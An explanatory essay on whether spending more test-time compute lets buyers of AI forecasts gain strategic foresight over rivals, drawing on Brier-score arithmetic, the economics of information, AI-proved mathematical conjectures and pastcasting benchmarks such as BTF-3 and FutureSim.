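# Does test-time compute scaling turn strategic foresight into a purchasable advantage?

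## What buying foresight would require

AI models often answer better when they do more computing on each question, and some companies now use this to sell forecasts of world events. In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander tried one of these services and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so he asked the company FutureSearch's AI system how likely it was that the US rate of such infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of credits, the system gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Among its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the US does not routinely count cases, so even a real fall would be hard to prove.

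Alexander then compared the $8 answer with two other forecasts. Preseen, a rival company, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The similarity of the three forecasts suggests that the $8 answer was sensible but doesn't show that it was accurate, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040. Alexander estimated that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks to answer a question like this.

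If $8 buys a forecast of that quality, $8,000 might buy a better one, and a firm or government with more money could see further ahead than its rivals. That depends partly on what the computing does and what the rivals do.

### Spending more computing on a question

A developer uses training compute before release to set a model's internal parameters. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computing that the trained model uses each time somebody asks it something. Raschka (2025), in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, compares it to giving a person more time to think. For a buyer, the important difference is that all of a developer's customers share the benefit of its training run, but each customer decides how much test-time compute to use on a question and pays for it separately. Developers also train models to reason at length, which makes extra test-time compute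 more useful, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats training and repeated answering as uses of a single compute budget.

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model reason for longer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response twice as long takes roughly twice the compute. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and later steps can correct earlier ones. Researchers can also force a model to continue reasoning through a method called budget forcing, which Raschka describes. A program adds the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning, and the model goes on to check what it has written.

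A buyer can pay for repeated attempts instead. The model answers the same question several times and some rule turns the answers into one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(at least one attempt is right) × P(the rule picks a right one, given that there is one)

More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer is right, but the right one still has to be identified, and how hard that is depends on the subject. A program can run candidate computer code on test examples and keep whatever passes, but forecasts about 2040 can't be checked against the outcome yet. Forecasters therefore tend to average their attempts into a combined forecast, called an ensemble.

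The money can also buy more searches or more agents. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested raising the limit on an agent's searches from 15 to as many as 100. It also tested telling agents to keep looking after their first answer, because they often stopped early. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that ten teams of ten agents beat a hundred agents working alone on 10 of 12 tasks. On tasks such as formal proofs and code for graphics chips, the researchers could keep the best attempt because a program could score every one, but a forecasting team has no such program.

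Researchers often call repeated attempts parallel scaling and longer reasoning sequential scaling, and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) adds hybrids of the two. Forecasting services mix them freely. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that organises its searches, repeated attempts and final answer. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes results on BTF-3, a set of forecasting questions with known outcomes, in which the same model can appear both in FutureSearch's scaffold and in the model vendor's own. A review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, puts the value of good scaffolding at about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

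Customers see little of this process. In December 2026, *Forecast*, the manual page for FutureSearch's service, listed two effort settings and described them as trading cost for accuracy. Low effort took three to five minutes and cost $0.25 to $3 a question, while high effort took five to ten minutes and cost $2 to $5.

### Scoring a forecast

We need a score to tell whether a more expensive forecast is better. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

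Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) part comes from the event itself. When the true chance is 70%, it equals 0.21, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it. Money can only reduce (q − p)², the forecaster's own error. A forecaster's edge is how much more accurate its forecast is than rivals' forecasts or the market price. If a rival says 60% here, the rival's error is 0.01, so the perfect forecaster's edge is 0.01 per question. Telling an edge of that size from luck takes a lot of questions. On Alexander's question about colds, if infections do not halve, FutureSearch's 7% will score 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.0077, which will be almost no evidence about which system is better.

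The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble that averages its members' forecasts. Suppose one member gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 80%, so the ensemble's forecast is 70%. If the event happens, the members score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while the ensemble scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, an average of 0.50, while the ensemble scores 0.49. The improvement is 0.01 either way because it depends only on how far the two forecasts disagree. An ensemble therefore never scores worse than its members do on average, though it can easily score worse than its best member. Repeated attempts by one model also tend to share mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

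### Foresight against rivals

Strategic foresight means forecasts good enough to change a decision someone makes in competition with rivals. Business strategy research uses the term similarly. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) define it as the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they unfold. They tested it on 30 live Kickstarter fundraising campaigns by having AI models and people predict which campaign in each pair would raise more. The best model ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, and the best human about 60%. An ensemble of all the models did worse than the best model alone.

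Public officials usually mean something broader by "foresight". In the UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, it covers tools such as scenarios and horizon scanning, which help a department prepare for many possible futures. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures likewise treats it as a deliberate process for considering a range of futures. A good set of scenarios may be very valuable to a ministry, but it contains no probability to score, so there is no simple way to find out whether spending twice as much would have improved it.

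In an example from FutureSearch's manual, buyers are deciding what to offer for a house near Melbourne listed at $575,000. Two other parties have inspected it without making an offer. The system gives a 48% chance that the seller accepts $566,000 with settlement in 90 days, and a 66% chance for $571,000 with settlement in 30 days. Buyers who had planned to make the lower offer might raise it after seeing this forecast. Part of the benefit is absolute, because a suitable offer saves both buyers and seller weeks of haggling, and part is relative, because the buyers get the house instead of the other parties.

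Foresight can bring an absolute gain, which comes from deciding better and which everyone can have at once, or a relative gain, which goes to one party because others know less. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) separates the two in a small model. Each person in a community holds claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is poor. People can trade these claims beforehand, at 0.3 units of present corn for each good-year unit and 0.5 for each poor-year unit. One person learns in secret that the year will be good. Her poor-year claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she sells all 80 for 40 units of present corn and uses it to buy 133 more good-year units. She ends up with 333, at her neighbours' expense. If everyone had learned the news together, prices would have moved at once and each person would have kept 200.

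In that version, shared knowledge is worth nothing, because nobody can grow any more corn. Hirshleifer then lets each person give up one unit now to produce 2.5 extra units in one kind of year, which they must choose in advance. Without news, they all prepare for the poor year, when corn is scarce. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they prepare for that instead and each ends up with 202.5 units rather than 200, whereas a person who learns it alone ends up with 337.5. Because the private gain is so much larger, Hirshleifer thought people might spend more on private foreknowledge than it is worth to society. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, agreed that new private information benefits its owner. They added that spreading information somebody already holds has social value, and that producing more private information can do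 harm even when it costs nothing.

### Four conditions

A buyer who wants a relative gain needs more than an accurate forecast. Barney (2000), in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, gives four tests of whether a resource can keep a firm ahead: value, rareness, imitability and substitutability. For foresight bought with compute, the corresponding conditions are response (spending raises accuracy), exclusivity (rivals cannot match it), payoff (the buyer can turn accuracy into gain) and persistence (the lead lasts).

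Response fails when more analysis doesn't improve the forecast. Paying for a study of past lottery draws is a clear case, because the draws are random and the true odds are already public. Response can also fail less obviously, when the deciding fact is undisclosed or hasn't happened yet, and more searching only finds more articles that lack it.

An accurate forecast gives a firm no advantage over rivals who have the same one. Barney (1986) argues in *Strategic Factor Markets* that to profit from a forecast, a firm usually has to buy something first, such as land or another company. If other bidders expect the same future, they bid up the price until the gain is gone. To earn above-normal profit, a firm needs either more accurate expectations than the other bidders or luck. Barney also argued that firms should study their own skills and capabilities rather than the competitive environment,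 because studying the environment cannot be expected to improve some firms' expectations more than others'. An AI system that reads public websites is studying the environment in this sense, and a rival can ask the same service the same question for a few dollars. The argument would weaken if deeper analysis kept producing better forecasts and only some firms could afford it.

Private information can also keep a firm ahead. If good AI forecasts become common, Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to move to firms with proprietary data, a distinctive way of framing the problem, or the ability to act sooner. In an example from FutureSearch's manual, the system was asked how many subscribers a business would have if it held its price. With no information about the business, it gave a range of 660 to 22,000. Two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new customers narrowed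 the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. A narrower range isn't always more accurate, but a competitor without those two sentences would have been unlikely to produce it.

Hirshleifer wrote that "Information is of value only if it can affect action." Knowing that a train will be late, for example, has little payoff for a passenger with no other way to travel. Even people who can act on information may only be able to do so on a small scale. Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years failing to enforce the patent. Whitney was the first to know that cotton and the land that grew it were about to change in value, and in principle he could have speculated on that. But a speculator can bet only what he has or can raise, and many things besides the gin moved the price of cotton. Selling the information lets its owner profit beyond the limits of his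 own wealth, but he must convince buyers that he has it, since anyone can claim to know the future. The gain also has to exceed the cost of the forecast.

A forecasting advantage can disappear when rivals copy the method or when a newer model gives everyone the same accuracy for less money. Alexander thought the specialist forecasting firms had little protection against the big AI developers, and one founder who claimed large trading profits told him that people with similar systems were already competing for the same money. How long a lead must last depends on the decision. A trader may need it for only a few seconds, while a company that builds a factory based on a forecast needs its rivals to stay behind for years.

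## Mathematics and reasoning tests: what more computing per question buys

Mathematics is a good place to start measuring how performance responds to extra compute, because a maths test has an answer key. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart of its scores on AIME, a difficult competition exam for American high-school students. The scores rose in a nearly straight line as test-time compute increased along a logarithmic axis. As the philosopher Toby Ord explained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), each equal step along that axis multiplies the compute instead of adding to it, so steady gains in score required exponentially more compute.

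### Logarithmic returns

A straight line on such a chart has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the rise on OpenAI's chart as roughly 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, which makes b about 30 points. OpenAI left the amounts off the axis, so suppose that a score of 20% cost $1 a question. A score of 50% would then cost $10, and a score of 80% would cost $100. The first extra $9 buys 30 points and the next $90 buys another 30.

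If two buyers use the same model, the gap between their scores depends on the ratio of their budgets. A buyer who spends $10 a question leads a rival who spends $1 by 30 points. The rival can halve that lead by spending about $2.20 more a question, while the leader would have to spend another $90 to double it. Catching up is therefore much cheaper than pulling further ahead. Each tenfold increase in spending must also eventually add fewer points, because no score can exceed 100%, so a buyer near the top pays even more for each point.

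Ord's most striking example was o3, the model OpenAI announced after o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, o3 scored 88% at its most expensive setting, while the best o1 result was 32%. But that setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It appeared to cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. The published cost estimate for o3's cheaper setting later rose from $20 to $200 a puzzle, so Ord (2025) inferred that the expensive setting had really cost about $30,000. Prices have fallen a long way since, but lower prices don't by themselves change how scores rise with compute.

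Brute force typically needs exponentially more computing for steady gains. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had models attempt each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best solution. Plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the share of problems solved also looked like a straight line between about 20% and 80%. One reason is that tests mix easy and hard problems. A problem that a model has a 30% chance of solving on each attempt takes two attempts for an even chance of success, while one with a 0.3% chance takes about 231. If a test has problems at every level in between, each doubling of the attempts brings a new batch within reach.

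A buyer therefore can't tell from a straight line whether a model reasons well or just tries often. In his essay for Forethought, Ord suggested looking for a steeper line or a higher plateau. In the example above, halving the price of compute would cut the cost of an 80% score from $100 to $50, but doubling the slope would cut it to $10.

### What a checker adds

Repeated attempts are only useful if something can pick out the right answer. A method called best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so with a perfect checker the model succeeds about 97% of the time. This gain depends on the attempts being independent. If the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, its average is also 30%,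 but making ten attempts at each problem doesn't raise it.

Without a checker, the usual substitute is a majority vote, in which the most common answer wins. A vote can work even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each. After 100 attempts, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. But suppose the model is still right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, perhaps because it misreads the question. A vote over 100 attempts then costs 100 times as much as a single attempt and is right only about 4% of the time.

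Many systems use a second model as an imperfect checker. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this and one other way of using extra test-time compute on maths problems. Earlier research had found mostly negative results for several such methods. In the first method, a program searched for solutions that scored well with a verifier, a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. In the second, the model adapted its answers to the problem as it went along, for example by revising earlier attempts.

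Which method worked best depended on how hard the problem was for the model. An easy problem may need only a small correction to a nearly right draft, while a hard one may need a different approach. Snell and colleagues chose the method and the amount of compute for each problem based on its difficulty, which made their use of compute more than four times as efficient as plain best-of-n. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and added that the best method also depends on the model and the verifier. Two buyers with the same budget can therefore get quite different results.

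With a poor judge, more computing per question can make answers worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this in a simplified mathematical model where a judge scores each answer by its distance from the judge's estimate of the right answer. When the judge is perfect and keeps the best of k answers, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k². When the judge's estimate is far enough off, increasing k beyond an optimal number increases the error.

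Suppose, for example, that the true answer is 10, the model's guesses centre on 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge wrongly gives higher ratings to guesses closer to 12. A single guess has an average squared error of 5. With 30 guesses, the one the judge rates highest is typically close to 10, and the error falls to about 0.2. With 1,000 guesses, the top-rated one is typically near 11.2, and the error rises to about 1.7. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number of attempts when small language models answered school maths problems and other models judged the answers. In their theory, extra attempts help less as the task gets harder.

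Although forecasters cannot check an answer until the event resolves, they can learn from past questions which way of combining attempts works best overall. They can also check parts of the work, such as whether a cited article exists. But neither method raises a forecaster's accuracy from 30% to 97%, so the gains from repeated attempts in mathematics are a poor guide to the gains in forecasting.

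### Making up for a weaker model

For a buyer who has plenty of money but no access to the best model, the results on small models are encouraging, but they come from maths tests, where a verifier can do much of the job of picking out correct answers. Snell and colleagues found that, on problems a smaller model could already sometimes solve, extra test-time compute could lift it above a model 14 times larger. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

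*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) covers a wider range of tests. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doesn't necessarily share his conclusions. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international limit on training compute, and he wanted to know whether developers could get round it by using more compute at test time. He grouped published results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

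In every half-year release period, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and, on most tests, levelled off at a higher number. The gain per token showed no consistent trend. These results compare different models within each period, rather than one model given more and more tokens, but they do show that the models using the most tokens were usually not the highest-scoring ones.

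Ruiloba Portilla also estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much test-time compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. In his example, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. That is only 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a smaller model usually needs less computing for each one.

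Suppose a rival's model answers a question for $2, and a buyer's model had a tenth of the training compute but costs the same per token. The buyer's model needs 14 to 25 times as many tokens to match the quality of that answer, so the buyer pays $28 to $50. That is a trivial sum for a company deciding whether to build a factory, but a trading firm with 10,000 questions a day would pay an extra $260,000 to $480,000 daily. Training a better model is a large one-time cost, whereas the buyer pays this premium on every question, so using more tokens suits a buyer with a few important questions far better than one with many.

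At some point, extra tokens also stop making up for less training. A buyer with one-hundredth of the training compute would need roughly 200 to 600 times the tokens to catch up, if the same rate held that far, and the weaker model may well stop improving before then, however much more the buyer spends.

A weaker model seems to be the worst substitute for a stronger one on hard questions. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models (models that anyone with the hardware can download and run) that OpenAI released together. The larger one was trained with about nine times as much compute. He plotted their scores at low, medium and high effort, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench,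 which tests how well agents use tools while dealing with customers. The larger model's advantage in gain per token tended to appear on the harder tests, although these gains are rough estimates because each model was tested at only three effort settings.

Most buyers can rent the best public model. The amount of extra computing a weaker model needs to match a stronger one matters more when a developer keeps its strongest model private, as OpenAI did with the one it used on mathematics in September 2026.

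### Where the gains of reasoning models came from

Developers made reasoning models through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and whatever leads to right answers is reinforced. The resulting models reason better and at much greater length. Which of these changes raised the scores matters to a buyer, because only the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question.

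In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tried to separate the gains due to training from those due to longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was Sonnet 3.7's starting point. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning and measured how far the older model fell below that line at its own length. He credited this gap to training, because the number of tokens was the same, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

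| Test | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice for the AIME exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the older model's and cost 30 times as much. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had analysed the same two models and attributed about half the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. They counted the whole improvement from the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off as training. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7's answers contained about twice as much reasoning as the older model's, so part of that improvement came from length, which Ord's method corrects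 for.

His percentages still come from a single pair of models, and the split is a little artificial. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning made the extra tokens useful, so a buyer needed both the new model and the bigger budget.

Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with more test-time compute, adding that compute is often more efficient. It also thinks Ord may have understated the returns, because he mostly left out methods such as best-of-n.

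Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much additional training can improve performance. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses a second chart from OpenAI's o1 announcement, which shows that 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At this rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match what 100 times as much test-time compute achieved. Epoch AI replies that the estimate relies on a few points from a chart without numbers on its compute axis, and that better training algorithms can make the line much steeper. One comparison found that a newer algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at a far smaller scale. Epoch AI also argues that the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly, partly because newer models need fewer tokens to reach it.

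If Epoch AI is right, next year's model may need much less reasoning to give the same answer that a buyer gets by spending heavily on today's model. The spending would then get the buyer the better answer some months sooner.

### Famous problems and their budgets

In 2026 AI systems began to prove famous open conjectures, and for a few of these proofs the amount of computing used is public. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 1 September OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A group of about 10,000 agents settled Navier–Stokes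 by finding a flow that breaks down, which took them about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker public model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Executives told reporters that the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) priced the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems at $15 million, based on GPT-6 Astra's customer prices. The Navier–Stokes share would come to $6.5 million.

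This success depended on the researchers' judgement and a better model as well as the amount of compute. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result. They also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a better version of the model partway through. A buyer with the same token budget but an older model and less judgement might have got nothing.

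A month later OpenAI spent far less on each problem. It announced the new results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, of which OpenAI counted 63% as full solutions. They estimated that the compute cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the total was $1,100 to $11,000 per result, still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI would have to retry the 3,600 or so failed problems with ten times the budget to learn what more money buys.

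On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used. The claim in the title is plausible, but without that figure it remains a guess.

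The Riemann proof also shows the value of a checker. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it within a day, using several proof-checking programs. The organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in it. Hardly anyone can follow the argument, which would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. With a checker, a buyer can pay for far more reasoning than anybody could read and still trust the result. No program can check a forecast of 7% in this way, so a 60,000-page argument for it would be useless.

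Even in mathematics, somebody has to confirm that the checked statement is the one people care about. OpenAI's proof lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

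The other conditions fared less well than response. OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had spent almost a year on related fluid equations. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI said that it had not looked at their data and that its proof was quite different, though it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Willison worries that just knowing a solution exists may now be enough to make someone spend millions of dollars to get there first, in which case secrecy protects a lead only until others suspect it exists.

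The direct payoff was also small. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize, which is less than it spent, and presented the proof as evidence of how fast its models were improving. Anyone can use a published proof for free. By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger solution to the same problem. OpenAI keeps the credit for being first, but a firm that wanted to know something its rivals didn't would have lost that advantage once it published the proof.

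Few people foresaw the Riemann proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Further attempts by the same model could easily have repeated that mistake, and forecasting has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to catch it.

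## Controlled forecasting experiments: accuracy against cost

A company that doubles its forecasting budget may wait months before enough questions resolve to show whether its forecasts improved. By then, the news, the questions and its rivals' systems will have changed too. Researchers avoid these problems with pastcasting. They give an AI system questions that have already resolved, let it see only what was available before the outcome, and score its answers immediately. They can then ask the same questions again with a bigger budget and change nothing else.

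The hard part of these experiments is keeping the outcome from the model, which may have learned it in training or may find it through a search engine that returns pages from after the supposed date. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was researching the Winter Olympics as if the date were 30 January 2026, using a commercial search engine with a date filter. The search engine returned a wiki page dated 9 January that listed the medallists in a ski race held on 8 February, presumably because somebody had edited the page after the race.

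### A frozen copy of the web

FutureSearch, which sold Alexander his $8 forecast, built Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3) to test its own system. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the outcome. An agent starts on a simulated date, runs dozens of searches, reads dozens of pages and gives a probability or, for a question about a number, a distribution over possible values. FutureSearch uses the Brier score for probabilities, scores distributions on the same scale, and combines the results into a pooled score, where lower is better. It has published results for two sets, of 1,907 and 2,386 questions, whose scores aren't comparable with each other.

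FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) covers the smaller set, of 1,907 questions. A forecast by a leading model cost about $1, so one pass through the set cost about $2,000. The newest models at maximum effort cost more than $3 a forecast, or over $6,000 a pass, and FutureSearch left them out of that comparison.

The cost of a pass limits how small a difference FutureSearch can detect. Its system beat Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort by 0.010, with an uncertainty of about ±0.003, on the 1,810 questions that both answered. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many questions and cost four times as much.

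The larger set includes some of the newest models at xhigh, the top effort setting for several of them. FutureSearch ran these tests between June and August 2026.

| Agent | Effort setting | End of training data | Pooled score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's ensemble | several runs combined | up to May 2026 | 0.116 (0.109–0.123) |
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | May 2026 | 0.120 (0.113–0.128) |
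| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | January 2026 | 0.132 (0.125–0.139) |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | April 2026 | 0.135 (0.129–0.141) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | February 2026 | 0.137 (0.131–0.144) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | xhigh | about November 2025 | 0.141 (0.134–0.148) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | January 2026 | 0.142 (0.135–0.149) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | not given | about June 2025 | 0.149 (0.142–0.156) |
| GLM-5.3 | not given | about July 2025 | 0.149 (0.143–0.155) |

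The gap between 0.149 and 0.116 can't be attributed to spending, because the model, the effort setting and the end of the training data all change from row to row, and no model appears at two settings. GPT-6 Astra at low effort beat Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 at xhigh by 0.006 and 0.007, which suggests a better model can outweigh a higher setting. But GPT-6 Astra's training data also ended at least three months later than theirs.

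The simulated dates fall in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5's training data runs into May, so FutureSearch checked whether the model had seen any outcomes. It asked the model about five events from May, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest, and the model got all five wrong. The model's lead over other models was also no larger on the questions that resolved soonest. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes, but it accepts that a model with more recent knowledge of the news may search better. Part of Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 may therefore come from the four extra months of news in its training data.

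The search engine could also leak information about later events. For each query, it runs a live Google search and removes every page that isn't in the frozen copy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that, in the previous edition of the benchmark, pages that became prominent because of later events can rise to the top of the results. FutureSearch acknowledges this possible leak, and BTF-3 uses the same search engine. If agents that search more also pick up more of these hints, the benchmark will exaggerate the returns to spending.

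FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells forecasts. It wrote the questions, built the search engine and entered the winning system. Epoch AI leaves that system out of its chart of BTF-3 results because it is an ensemble rather than a single model. FutureSearch warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps working on, and it treats live tournaments as the real test.

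### The same model in two scaffolds

On the smaller set, FutureSearch ran each model once in FutureSearch's own scaffold and once in the model vendor's, keeping the prompt and questions the same. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its vendor's scaffold, at about four times the cost per forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities are typically 15 percentage points away from the true chance, an improvement of 0.009 would reduce that gap to about 12 points. A company deciding how much to offer for a takeover target would pay a few dollars more for that improvement.

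Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change from the same switch at high effort. FutureSearch traces the difference to ordinary design choices, such as how many turns an agent may take and whether it runs its searches one at a time or together. The price did not indicate which model would benefit, so a buyer who had tried only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that the expensive scaffold was always better and paid several times as much for every model.

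At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 scored 0.007 worse in the vendor's scaffold than in FutureSearch's. The two scaffolds tied on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the vendor's scaffold scored 0.154 on yes-or-no questions, while FutureSearch's scored 0.145, hardly worse than its 0.143 at 30 days. The vendor's scaffold was ahead on 51% of individual questions, but its worst misses were bigger. The evidence for the 60-day gap is fairly weak (p = 0.03, among several comparisons). If the gap holds up, the choice of scaffold matters more for longer-range questions, which are the ones strategists usually care about, though 60 days is still a short time for a company planning a factory.

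### Turning up the effort setting

FutureSim is the cleanest test of effort. It gives an agent about three months of news, from late December 2025 to March 2026, one simulated day at a time. As new articles arrive each day, the agent can revise its forecasts on 330 questions that Goel and colleagues generated from Al Jazeera reports. The questions are open-ended, so for "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" the agent has to come up with names and give each a probability. FutureSim scores forecasts with a variant of the Brier score, in which a confident right answer gets 1, no answer gets 0 and a confident wrong answer gets −1.

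Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its effort settings (none, low, medium, high and xhigh). Its accuracy rose with effort up to high, where the agent also used its tools much more, but did not improve further at xhigh. The probability scores followed the same pattern. With no reasoning, the model's probabilities scored far worse than giving no answer would have, although its top guesses were not so bad. Reasoning seems to have improved both its guesses and its judgment of how sure to be.

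New information improved accuracy more than the last increase in effort did. At the xhigh effort setting, GPT 5.5's top guess was right on 24.8% of questions by the end, but only on 17.9% when the researchers stopped supplying new articles on the first day. In a separate test, they asked each question one day before it resolved. An agent that could search freely got 31.2% right, about twice as many as one that received only the results of a single search. These comparisons cover only one model. The agent also both thought and searched more at higher effort settings, so the comparisons don't show which of the two raised accuracy.

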